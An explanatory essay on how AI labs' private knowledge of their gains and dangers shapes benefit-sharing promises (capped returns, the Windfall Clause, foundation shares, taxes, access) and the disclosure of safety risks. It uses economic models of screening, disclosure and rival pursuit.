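A lab's promise to share the gains from AI is harder to check than a promise to publish a model's weights by a certain date, because the lab knows far more than outsiders about how large the gains are and can often choose when and where they appear. Economists have studied similar problems since the early 1980s, mainly for regulated utilities and government suppliers. They worked out how much extra profit (informational rent) a government has to leave with a company whose costs it can't see.

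### Paying a lab that hides its costs

In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson published the standard model of a regulator dealing with a monopolist whose costs it does not know. Asking the company doesn't help, because it gains by exaggerating its costs. The regulator can instead use what economists call screening, which means offering a menu of deals designed so that a low-cost company prefers one and a high-cost company prefers another.

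Suppose a government wants a lab to deploy a medical model in hospitals. Deploying it in q hundred hospitals is worth 10q − q²/2 million dollars to the public. The next hundred hospitals are then worth about 10 − q million dollars, so each addition is worth less than the one before. Serving each hundred hospitals costs the lab either $2 million or $4 million, with equal odds, and only the lab knows which.

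If the government knew the lab's cost, it would expand deployment until the next unit was worth exactly what it cost. It would buy 8 units from a low-cost lab for 16, or 6 units from a high-cost lab for 24. After paying, the public would be better off by 32 in the first case and 18 in the second, an average of 25.

But if the government offers those two deals without knowing the lab's cost, a low-cost lab will pretend to have high costs. It will collect 24 for 6 units that cost it 12, making a profit of 12. The government could prevent this by raising the payment for 8 units to 28, so that the low-cost lab makes the same profit by choosing honestly. The public's average gain would then fall to 19.

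The government does better if it also shrinks the deal meant for the high-cost lab, so that a low-cost lab has less to gain from taking it. This is the best menu:

| Deal | Low-cost lab's profit | High-cost lab's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units for 24 | 24 − 16 = 8 | 24 − 32 = −8 |
| 4 units for 16 | 16 − 8 = 8 | 16 − 16 = 0 |

A high-cost lab would lose money on the larger deal, so it takes the smaller one. A low-cost lab earns 8 from either deal, so a payment slightly above 24 would make it choose the larger one. Its rent of 8 is the cost difference of 2 multiplied by the 4 units in the smaller deal.

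Each unit in the smaller deal therefore costs the government 4 if the lab has high costs, and adds 2 to the rent if the lab has low costs. Because the two cases are equally likely, the government should treat each unit as costing 6, so it stops buying at 4 units, where 10 − q = 6.

The public gains 20 on average from this menu, which is 5 less than with full information. The government pays the low-cost lab a rent of 8 half the time, which accounts for 4 of the 5. No one receives the other 1, which is lost because a high-cost lab serves 400 hospitals when it should serve 600. An audit that revealed the true cost would be worth up to 5 to the government.

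If the government buys again the next year, the lab has more reason to hide its costs. A low-cost lab that chooses honestly earns 8 in the first year, but the government then knows the lab's costs and pays only 16 for 8 units in the second, which leaves no profit. If the lab takes the smaller deal instead, it still earns 8 in the first year, and the government concludes that the lab's costs are high. It then offers 24 for 6 units in the second year, which earns the lab another 12. The government could promise not to use what it learns, but that promise would also be time-inconsistent.

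In 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a better-informed regulator, one that can see what a company spent but not whether it tried to economise. The best menu of contracts lets efficient companies choose a nearly fixed price and keep what they save, while less efficient ones choose to have part of their spending reimbursed. Profit-sharing raises the same difficulty, because auditors can confirm that a lab spent $5 billion on research but not that it needed to. If the lab has promised half its profit to charity, each extra dollar of spending costs its owners only 50 cents.

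### What outsiders would have to know

Under a benefit-sharing promise, the lab pays the public, so it may want to understate its gains rather than overstate its costs. The lab has usually also written the terms. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What outsiders must know | Who can know it | How gains can move or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | Each investor's cap and payouts so far | The lab and its investors | Raise the cap, or reinvest and pay nothing out |
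| Windfall Clause | The lab's profit and world output | Auditors and statistical agencies | Spend the profit, or split the company |
| Shares held by a foundation | The number of shares and their value | Any investor, once the shares are listed | Move business to a company with other owners, or hold the shares and give little |
| Tax on profits | Profit in each country | Tax authorities, which can demand records | Book the profit in a tax haven |
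| Free or cheap access | Which model people can use, and the price | Every user | Offer a weaker model than the lab keeps |

### A cap on investors' returns

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion.

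OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then. But outsiders could not add up the caps, so they could not tell how much OpenAI would have to earn before the nonprofit received anything.

One advantage of a cap over a share of profits is that nobody has to agree on what counts as profit, because the cap depends on money that investors have received. However, a company that reinvests everything can put off reaching the cap indefinitely. OpenAI partly addressed this by letting only board members without a financial stake vote on payouts.

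The cap could also change. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had altered the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times the investment within ten years.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that labs sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. The obligation works like income tax, but its brackets are based on the lab's profit as a share of world economic output.

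| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the lab donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a lab earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.41 trillion in the second bracket and 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the third, or $488 billion in total.

Signing such a promise early would cost little because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a lab had a 1% chance of reaching this level of profit and would then owe the same amount every year. At a 10% annual discount rate, the promise had an expected cost of about $650 million in 2019, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. No frontier lab appears to have signed such a promise.

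A lab that was merely very profitable would owe little under the clause. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a lab would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Even a lab with an annual profit of $330 billion, about what OpenAI's investors need in Peterson's demanding case, would donate only $2.1 billion.

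O'Keefe and colleagues worried that labs would get around the clause through contractual loopholes or accounting. For example, a lab could split into several companies. At today's world output, one company with a profit of $1.8 trillion would owe about $131 billion, but three companies earning $600 billion each would owe $14 billion in total. A well-written clause could prevent this by counting companies with the same owners as one. It would be harder to stop a lab from reducing what it owes by spending its profit on the next model, because much of that spending is genuine.

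### OpenAI's foundation and its shares

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company at that date, Microsoft owned about 27%, and staff and other investors owned 47%. The Foundation appoints the company's whole board and holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

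The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The warrant would therefore start to pay at a company value of roughly $5 trillion, if the number of shares stayed the same.

The exchange made the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if it does extremely well. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps had limited investors and staff to $500 billion in total. If OpenAI produced $600 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the caps, compared with $156 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit's share would have been $4.5 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake, before counting the warrant. Any set of fixed caps leads to the same reversal at some level of success.

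Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up most of the rights to OpenAI's future profit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, defends the restructure in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) on the grounds that the nonprofit now has access to large resources before the most advanced AI arrives. That is a real benefit, because a claim on profits above the caps might have paid nothing for decades. But the caps were designed for the case where OpenAI succeeds enormously, and the nonprofit gave up the most in that case.

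Shares deal with hidden gains better than the other arrangements do. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI whether or not anyone knows what the company is worth. If OpenAI is hiding a valuable capability, the Foundation will benefit when that capability starts to earn money.

This protection fails if the money goes to a company that the Foundation does not own. Economists call this tunnelling. Suppose OpenAI's model finds a drug worth $1 billion, and OpenAI sells the rights for $10 million to a company that belongs to its executives. The Foundation's stake would lose about $257 million in value, and outsiders would not notice unless they knew what the drug was worth.

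A foundation can also own valuable shares and give away little of their value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in share rights at the end of 2025, and granted about $41 million that year. Giving has since increased. The Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). US law requires many private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The rule doesn't cover every charity, but 5% of the Foundation's holdings would be more than $8 billion.

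### Anthropic's trust, fund and pledges

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, elects most of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's special class of shares carries no economic rights, so the trustees gain nothing through those shares when profits rise. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through another special share, which also carries no economic rights. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

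The money is supposed to come mainly from ordinary shares. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the original 5% at about $74 billion on 23 November, days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion more, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give.

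The founders have each pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion in total at the offering price. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders would keep their influence even if they honoured the pledges. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that a founder can give away 98% of those shares and still help decide how to cast the controlling votes.

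Outsiders can track these commitments fairly easily by counting shares and looking up the share price. But little obliges anyone to pay. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund and has published no timetable for its spending, and the founders can change their minds. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Openness pledges ran into the same problem.

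### Taxes and public funds

A government can make a lab pay and can demand to see its records. It also answers to voters, whereas a lab chooses who receives its gifts. A voluntary clause appeals to O'Keefe and colleagues because it needs no political majority and can send money abroad.

Taxes depend on where a company reports its profit. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (2026) cites estimates that multinationals shift close to 40% of the profits they earn outside their home countries to tax havens. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (2026) found that oil and mining groups booked about 20 cents of each extra dollar of windfall profit in tax havens. These groups can't move their oil fields or mines, but a lab can assign the rights to its model to a subsidiary almost anywhere, so it could probably shift more.

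A public fund that owned shares in the lab would avoid this problem, because its stake would cover profit in every country. The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had discussed donating 1–5% of its shares to a US Public Wealth Fund, but that no terms were final. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, those shares would be worth about $25 to $125 for each American. The American Bazaar reports that the OpenAI Foundation is also exploring taxes on excess profits and funds like those of Norway and Alaska.

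### Sharing access instead of money

OpenAI's most recent plan puts more weight on access. Its chief executive and chief scientist set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", an advanced AI model for their own use (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They also want people to have a meaningful share of the prosperity AI creates, but the plan gives no percentage or means of transferring money. OpenAI announced on the day the plan appeared that it had filed confidentially for a possible share offering (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

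People know whether they can use a lab's model and what they pay for it, but they can't see how much better the lab's internal model is. A lab could give everyone a useful assistant and still keep most of the gains from its strongest model.

Access also spreads the benefit differently from a share of profits, and the hospital example can show how large the difference is. Suppose the lab's unit cost is 2, and users now buy access themselves at a single price. Their total benefit before paying is still 10q − q²/2. A foundation owns 26% of the lab and spends its share of the profit on the public. In the middle row, the lab discloses its method, an equal rival enters, and the two compete as in Cournot's model.

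| | Price | Users' gain | Lab's profit | Foundation's share | Users' gain plus foundation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab keeps its method secret | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| An equal rival enters | 4.7 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 16.1 |
| Access at cost | 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

When the rival enters, users gain 6.2 from lower prices and the foundation loses 2.3. The public is better off overall, but a foundation that looked only at its own income would vote for secrecy. Even if the foundation owned the whole lab and gave away all the profit, the public would get 24 from the secret model, compared with 32 from access at cost. The difference comes from people who would pay more than the model costs to run but less than the lab charges.

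The figures exclude the cost of developing the model, which providing access at cost would never recover. The bottom row is therefore realistic only for a model that has already earned back its development costs or has public funding.

The OpenAI Foundation faces this conflict directly because it controls the company and holds most of its wealth in the company's shares. If publishing a method reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose about $26 billion, slightly more than the $25 billion it has committed to health and AI resilience. It might publish anyway, since its stated mission is to benefit humanity. Anthropic's trustees have less reason to hesitate because their special shares would not lose value. But the company's Public Benefit Fund would shrink, and the founders' pledges would be worth less.

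### Can a withheld model still benefit the public?

A share of the profit from a secret model could still be worth a great deal. Some people, such as workers who have lost their jobs to AI, need money more than access to a model. Some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone, but the profit from them can be shared safely. A lab could keep a model that designs viruses away from the public, use it to develop vaccines, and donate most of the profit.

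Norway has shown that this can work with oil. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves much of the money in a fund for the whole population, most of whom don't know how to drill for oil. But Norway can measure what it taxes. Companies meter the barrels, and the state sets reference prices for tax purposes, so a company can't hide its profit by selling oil cheaply to its own subsidiary.

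Nobody meters a lab's use of its own model, and that use has no market price. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion on computing power for research and ends up with a model that will bring in $100 billion. US accounting rules generally treat research spending as a cost in the year it happens, so that year's accounts show a $20 billion cost and no gain. A promise based on that year's profit then pays nothing. Shareholders will benefit later, but until the lab reveals what it has built, outsiders have to rely on what it tells them about how much there is to share.

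A government could avoid relying on a lab's own account of its gains by charging labs for the computing power they use, which chip makers and cloud companies can count. But a lab whose research failed would owe as much as one that used the same computing power and got rich, so the most successful lab would keep the largest rent.

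## Why a lab may withhold evidence of danger

A lab also knows more than outsiders about the dangers of its own models. In theory, it shouldn't be able to keep that knowledge to itself. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if sellers can prove what they say and disclosure is free, they gain nothing by staying silent, because buyers treat silence as a sign of bad news. Nearly every seller therefore discloses.

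### Why silence should fail

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. A careful customer would ask why the salesman chose that chart and what other charts would have shown.

Suppose labs' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each point is worth $1 million in sales. Customers can check any score that a lab publishes. If no lab published, customers would assume that each model scored the average, 50, so every lab above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that the remaining labs scored between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so labs above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

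Unravelling stops early if customers aren't sure that a lab has a score to publish, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose one lab in five never ran the tests and can't prove it. Customers can't tell these labs from ones hiding a bad score. Labs that score below about 31 then stay silent, and customers value every silent lab at about $31 million. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the same obstacle in several later models, in which a sender can't prove that it has no evidence. AI labs are in this position because they can publish a test result but can't easily prove that they ran no other tests.

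Robert Verrecchia identified another obstacle in 1983. Disclosure may have a proprietary cost, which is the loss a company suffers when rivals act on what it reveals. Suppose labs' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, customers value each point at $1 million, and publishing a score costs a lab $10 million in this way. Only labs that score above 20 would publish. A lab that scores exactly 20 would earn $10 million either way, because publishing would bring in $20 million minus the cost, and customers would value silent labs at their average score of 10. If the cost were more than $50 million, no lab would publish.

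*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure is still possible despite some costs, as long as no company ends up with less after paying the cost than it would get by revealing the worst possible news for free. In the example, labs that score below 10 don't meet this condition, because they would pay $10 million to prove something worth less.

Test results also go out of date. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), outsiders can't see how old someone's information is. People with fresh information pay to certify it, while those with stale information keep quiet. By the same reasoning, a lab that last ran its full tests on an older version of its model would prefer not to say when it ran them.

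In all these cases, the lab is hiding bad news from potential customers. But evidence of danger can also show that a lab's technology is advanced. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous because it is so capable, and a rival would like to know that such a model exists.

### A warning that reaches a rival

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a warning that reaches both defenders and a rival lab. Defenders, such as the makers of vulnerable software, use it to protect themselves. The rival takes it as a hint that the sender is ahead and may speed up its own research, a response Ding calls pursuit.

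In the model, a lab runs tests that may produce proof of a danger. The lab may also have reached a technical milestone that puts it ahead of its rival, though the rival can still catch up. Ding calls a lab that has reached this milestone "advanced." Advanced labs find dangers more often, because more capable models can do more harm. When a lab issues a warning, it proves the danger but doesn't mention the milestone.

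The values below are for illustration, and the amounts of money could be in units of $10 million.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the tests find a danger | 0.2 |
| q | Chance that the lab is advanced if they do | 0.6 |
| q₀ | Chance that the lab is advanced if they don't | 0.2 |
| v_H, v_L | Rival's gain from speeding up if the lab is advanced, or if it isn't | 10, 0 |
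| c | Rival's cost of speeding up | 3 |
| h | Rival's extra cost once it knows the danger is real | 1 |
| K_H, K_L | Lab's loss from pursuit if it is advanced, or if it isn't | 2, 1 |
| b | Lab's benefit from issuing a warning | 1.5 |
| C | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning | 10 |

After a warning, speeding up costs the rival 3 + 1 = 4. It gains 10 if the lab is advanced and nothing otherwise, so it needs to believe that the chance of an advanced lab is at least 40%. Ding calls this threshold u:

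u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L) = 0.4

If the rival knew nothing about the tests, it would put the chance at 28%, which is too low to justify speeding up.

The lab has to validate its evidence and remove details that would help attackers. The cost of this work varies from case to case and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and C. The lab issues a warning if the benefit, b, exceeds this cost plus its expected loss from pursuit.

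If the rival never sped up in response to warnings, advanced labs would be as willing as other labs to issue them. Advanced labs would then issue 60% of warnings, which would give the rival a reason to speed up. But if the rival always sped up, an advanced lab would gain 1.5 from issuing a warning and lose 2 from the rival's response, so it would stay silent. Warnings would then come only from other labs, and the rival would gain nothing by speeding up.

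The outcome therefore lies in between. The rival speeds up after a share x of warnings, where

x = b/b† and b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2.8

With b = 1.5, this gives x = 0.54. If b reached 2.8, the rival would speed up after every warning.

At x = 0.54, an advanced lab issues a warning only if preparing it costs less than 1.5 − (2 × 0.54), or about 0.43. Costs run from 0 to 10, so advanced labs report 4.3% of the dangers they find. Other labs lose less from pursuit and report 9.6%. If pursuit were impossible, both kinds of lab would report 15%. Although the dangers they find are just as real, the labs with the most capable models therefore withhold warnings most often.

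When b is 1 or less, another possible outcome is that no lab issues a warning, because the rival would assume that any warning came from an advanced lab. Ding considers this outcome fragile. Labs that aren't advanced have less to fear from pursuit, so if a lab did warn, the rival should guess that it was one of them.

### Paying labs to issue warnings

Suppose a government pays labs for warnings and this raises b to 2.1.

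| | b = 1.5 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that advanced labs report | 4.3% | 6% |
| Dangers that other labs report | 9.6% | 13.5% |
| Rival's estimate, after a warning, that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings that lead to pursuit | 54% | 75% |
| All evaluations that lead to pursuit | 0.69% | 1.35% |

Both kinds of lab report more, but total pursuit nearly doubles. The payment leads more of the advanced labs to report, which gives the rival more reason to speed up. The rival then speeds up more often, which keeps enough advanced labs silent to hold its estimate at 40%. Someone who judged the policy by warnings alone would see more warnings from the same mix of labs and miss the faster race.

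Reporting and pursuit both rise only if pursuit hurts advanced labs more than others and reporting costs vary in a way that meets some fairly mild conditions. The estimate stays at 40% only under a stronger assumption, that every possible rival has the same threshold. If rivals' costs differ, the estimate rises with the payment, but by less than it would if rivals didn't change their behaviour.

To study safety, Ding adds an accident that would hurt both labs. A warning makes the accident less likely by prompting defenders to act, but any pursuit by the rival makes it more likely because the rival rushes. If avoiding the accident is the lab's only reward for issuing a warning, voluntary warnings reduce the risk overall. This is because the lab spends resources preparing the warning and suffers from any pursuit, so it would stay silent unless it expected the protection to outweigh the added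 danger.

This guarantee disappears once someone else rewards the lab. In Ding's illustration, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. Suppose the same is true here and an accident would cost the lab 25. A warning is then worth 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 to the lab, and any part of its total benefit, b, above that is subsidy. Without a subsidy, warnings prevent about 12 accidents per 100,000 evaluations. The best subsidy, 0.3 (b = 1.05), raises this to 13.5. At b = 1.5 the number falls to 11, and at b = 2.1 the added risk from pursuit cancels the whole benefit. Larger subsidies make accidents more likely than if labs never issued warnings.

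Publicity is also an outside reward. Ding notes that Sam Altman called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If a lab can win customers by advertising a danger, its warning is weaker evidence that warning people makes them safer. The guarantee also fails if the warning protects the lab's own users while pursuit endangers people whose losses the lab ignores.

Requiring labs to publish every danger they find wouldn't solve the problem in this example. The rival would know that 60% of the reports came from advanced labs and would speed up after each one. Each report would raise the probability of an accident by a net one percentage point. If defenders could use a warning to lower the probability by 5 points instead of 3, compulsory reporting would reduce the risk.

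### Reporting in confidence

Ding finds that a confidential channel can work much better than a larger subsidy. Suppose labs can report a danger to defenders without the rival finding out. Fewer defenders receive a confidential report, so it lowers the probability of an accident by only 2 points. Labs receive the same subsidy for either kind of report, the one that made b equal to 1.5.

If labs use both the public and confidential channels, advanced labs report 12.5% of the dangers they find and make about half of those reports in confidence. Other labs report 13.8%, all publicly. The rival speeds up after only 12.5% of public warnings, and accidents prevented rise from 11 to 61 per 100,000 evaluations. The rival can't speed up more often than this, because advanced labs would then report only in confidence, and public warnings would come only from labs that aren't worth chasing.

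The result depends on the channel not leaking, which is a strong assumption in AI. Google and Microsoft are among the companies best able to fix widely used software, but Google owns a frontier lab and Microsoft owns a large part of another.

### When the lead is too large

The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the sender's lead is so large that the race is effectively over, news of its progress should discourage the rival from investing, and v_H is smaller than v_L. Advanced labs then have an extra reason to publicise dangers, because a frightening demonstration may persuade competitors to give up. Ding cites work on patent races in which companies reveal their progress to discourage rivals.

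The first case probably describes frontier AI better now, since leads last for months and competitors have the money to respond. That could change if one lab's models sped up its research far more than its rivals' models sped up theirs. That lab would then lose less by being open about its progress, but it would also have less competition to restrain it.

### A rumour about fluid mechanics

There is little direct evidence that safety warnings make rivals speed up. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity, but the programme had existed since February. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. Anthropic also published performance results alongside its warning, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning.

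A case from mathematics shows more clearly that news of progress can prompt a competitor to act. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumours and a new internal model's jump in performance inspired the company to try that model on every Millennium problem that was still open.

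About 88 hours after the first AI agents started work, they had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once.

The rumour was partly wrong. It came from the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, or internal friction. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement.

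OpenAI therefore redirected a large amount of computing power because of an inaccurate rumour that contained nothing about the method. But the new model was already performing unusually well, and OpenAI might have tried it on these problems soon anyway. Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion output tokens, which would cost $7.5 million at $25 per million tokens. A lab that brought forward a major training run would spend far more. The rumour was also about a proof, not a danger, so it gave OpenAI no new reason to be careful.

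The episode may make outside researchers more secretive too. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the episode raised doubts about whether researchers can safely use labs' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI said it had not accessed any specific user's data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

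### Safety research that improves the product

Labs must also decide whether to publish their safety research, some of which has obvious commercial value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique for safety, but it also made models much more helpful to customers.

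*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Only one paper was about deliberately building a misbehaving model to study it, and none were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

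Commercial value evidently doesn't stop labs from publishing, since the most common subject of their papers was also one of the most useful for products. Labs may do more research on that subject because it is commercially valuable, and publish part of that research. Delaney and colleagues warn that a count of papers doesn't measure how much the labs keep private.

Labs have several reasons to keep safety research private besides protecting their products. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a lab might hide a technique that is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the lab wasn't using it. A lab that expects stricter regulation might hold back a technique until the rules arrive and competitors struggle to comply. A lab might also avoid publishing a problem it can't yet solve.

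A lab may also have more innocent reasons for withholding evidence. Writing a good paper takes time that a busy team may not have. Instructions for getting around a model's safeguards could help criminals. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about AI misbehaviour will learn to misbehave.

The post's evidence about what labs do is partly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to extreme risks, but added that colleagues might have had a different experience. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Two senior Anthropic researchers said that staff were largely free to publish, although not everything was published. The post concludes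 with confidence that labs keep some safety research private, but with much less confidence about why.

It also cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people in the self-driving car industry said that companies guarded crash data because it helped them build better cars. The same data is also evidence of danger. Records of an AI model's failures may be similar, because a lab can use them to train its next model to avoid those failures.

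### Why a lab might share a fix

A lab can gain when its rivals' models become safer. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers may lose trust in AI generally, and governments may restrict every lab.

Suppose a safety technique brings a lab an extra $20 million a year in sales as long as its rivals don't have it. Sharing it would cut the chance of a disaster at each of four rivals from 3% to 2% a year, and each disaster would cost the lab $1 billion. Sharing would therefore save the lab an expected $40 million a year, twice the sales it would lose. But if the technique brought in $50 million a year, the lab would keep it secret, even if a disaster would cost the public many times what it would cost the lab.

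This argument works best for rare failures, because customers can hardly tell which lab is better at preventing them. It doesn't work well for improvements that customers notice every day. Customers can easily tell when a model refuses fewer harmless requests than its competitors, so its developer has good reason to keep the advantage.

### How much safety work labs publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts published technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI. It leaves out model cards, the documents that labs publish about individual models.

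| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| January–May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 |

Alibaba published four such works in this period, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral published none. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published 22 in 2023 and 38 in 2025, and the 20 they published in the first five months of 2026 suggest a further rise. These figures don't show a general retreat from publishing safety research. But Google DeepMind's count fell between 2023 and 2025, which fits the reports that it had made publication harder.

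The leading labs publish the most safety research, though they would be expected to publish the least if fear of helping competitors were the main obstacle. But they also have large safety teams, so they may still be withholding a great deal. The index lists no safety research by DeepSeek or Mistral, but both release model weights, which outsiders can use to look for dangers.

Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted six company papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction to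 AI or relationships with it.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies avoid such research because their records could expose them to lawsuits and help competitors. The incentive is plausible, but the count is only weak evidence that it caused the gap, because only 6% of the universities' papers covered these subjects. Keyword searches of titles and abstracts can also miss relevant work. University researchers, however, rarely have access to the conversations in which people get bad medical advice or become attached to a chatbot. Companies have that access and can study the conversations without publishing what they find.

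## Ways to get safety information disclosed

A lab that studies its own models' failures can keep the results private unless outsiders have access to them or the power to demand them. That access or power can come from an agreement with the lab, safety laws, the rules for selling shares, or confidential channels.

| Route | Who sees the information | What the lab may hold back | Who decides | If the lab stays silent |
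|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The evaluators; the public reads their report | Whatever the agreement allows | The lab | No penalty, but evaluators may say so |
| Safety laws | Regulators; the public reads a shorter version | Trade secrets and security details | The lab first, then a regulator or court | Fines |
| Securities rules | Everyone | Facts that would not matter to investors | The company first, then the regulator or a court | Investors can sue |
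| Confidential channels | Officials or other labs | Whatever the parties agree | Usually the lab | Usually nothing, unless an employee reports it |

### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a team from METR had started on these terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact them.

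By then METR was studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The estimate is loose, and the team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the old one. Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks and rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give anything from 1.1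 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

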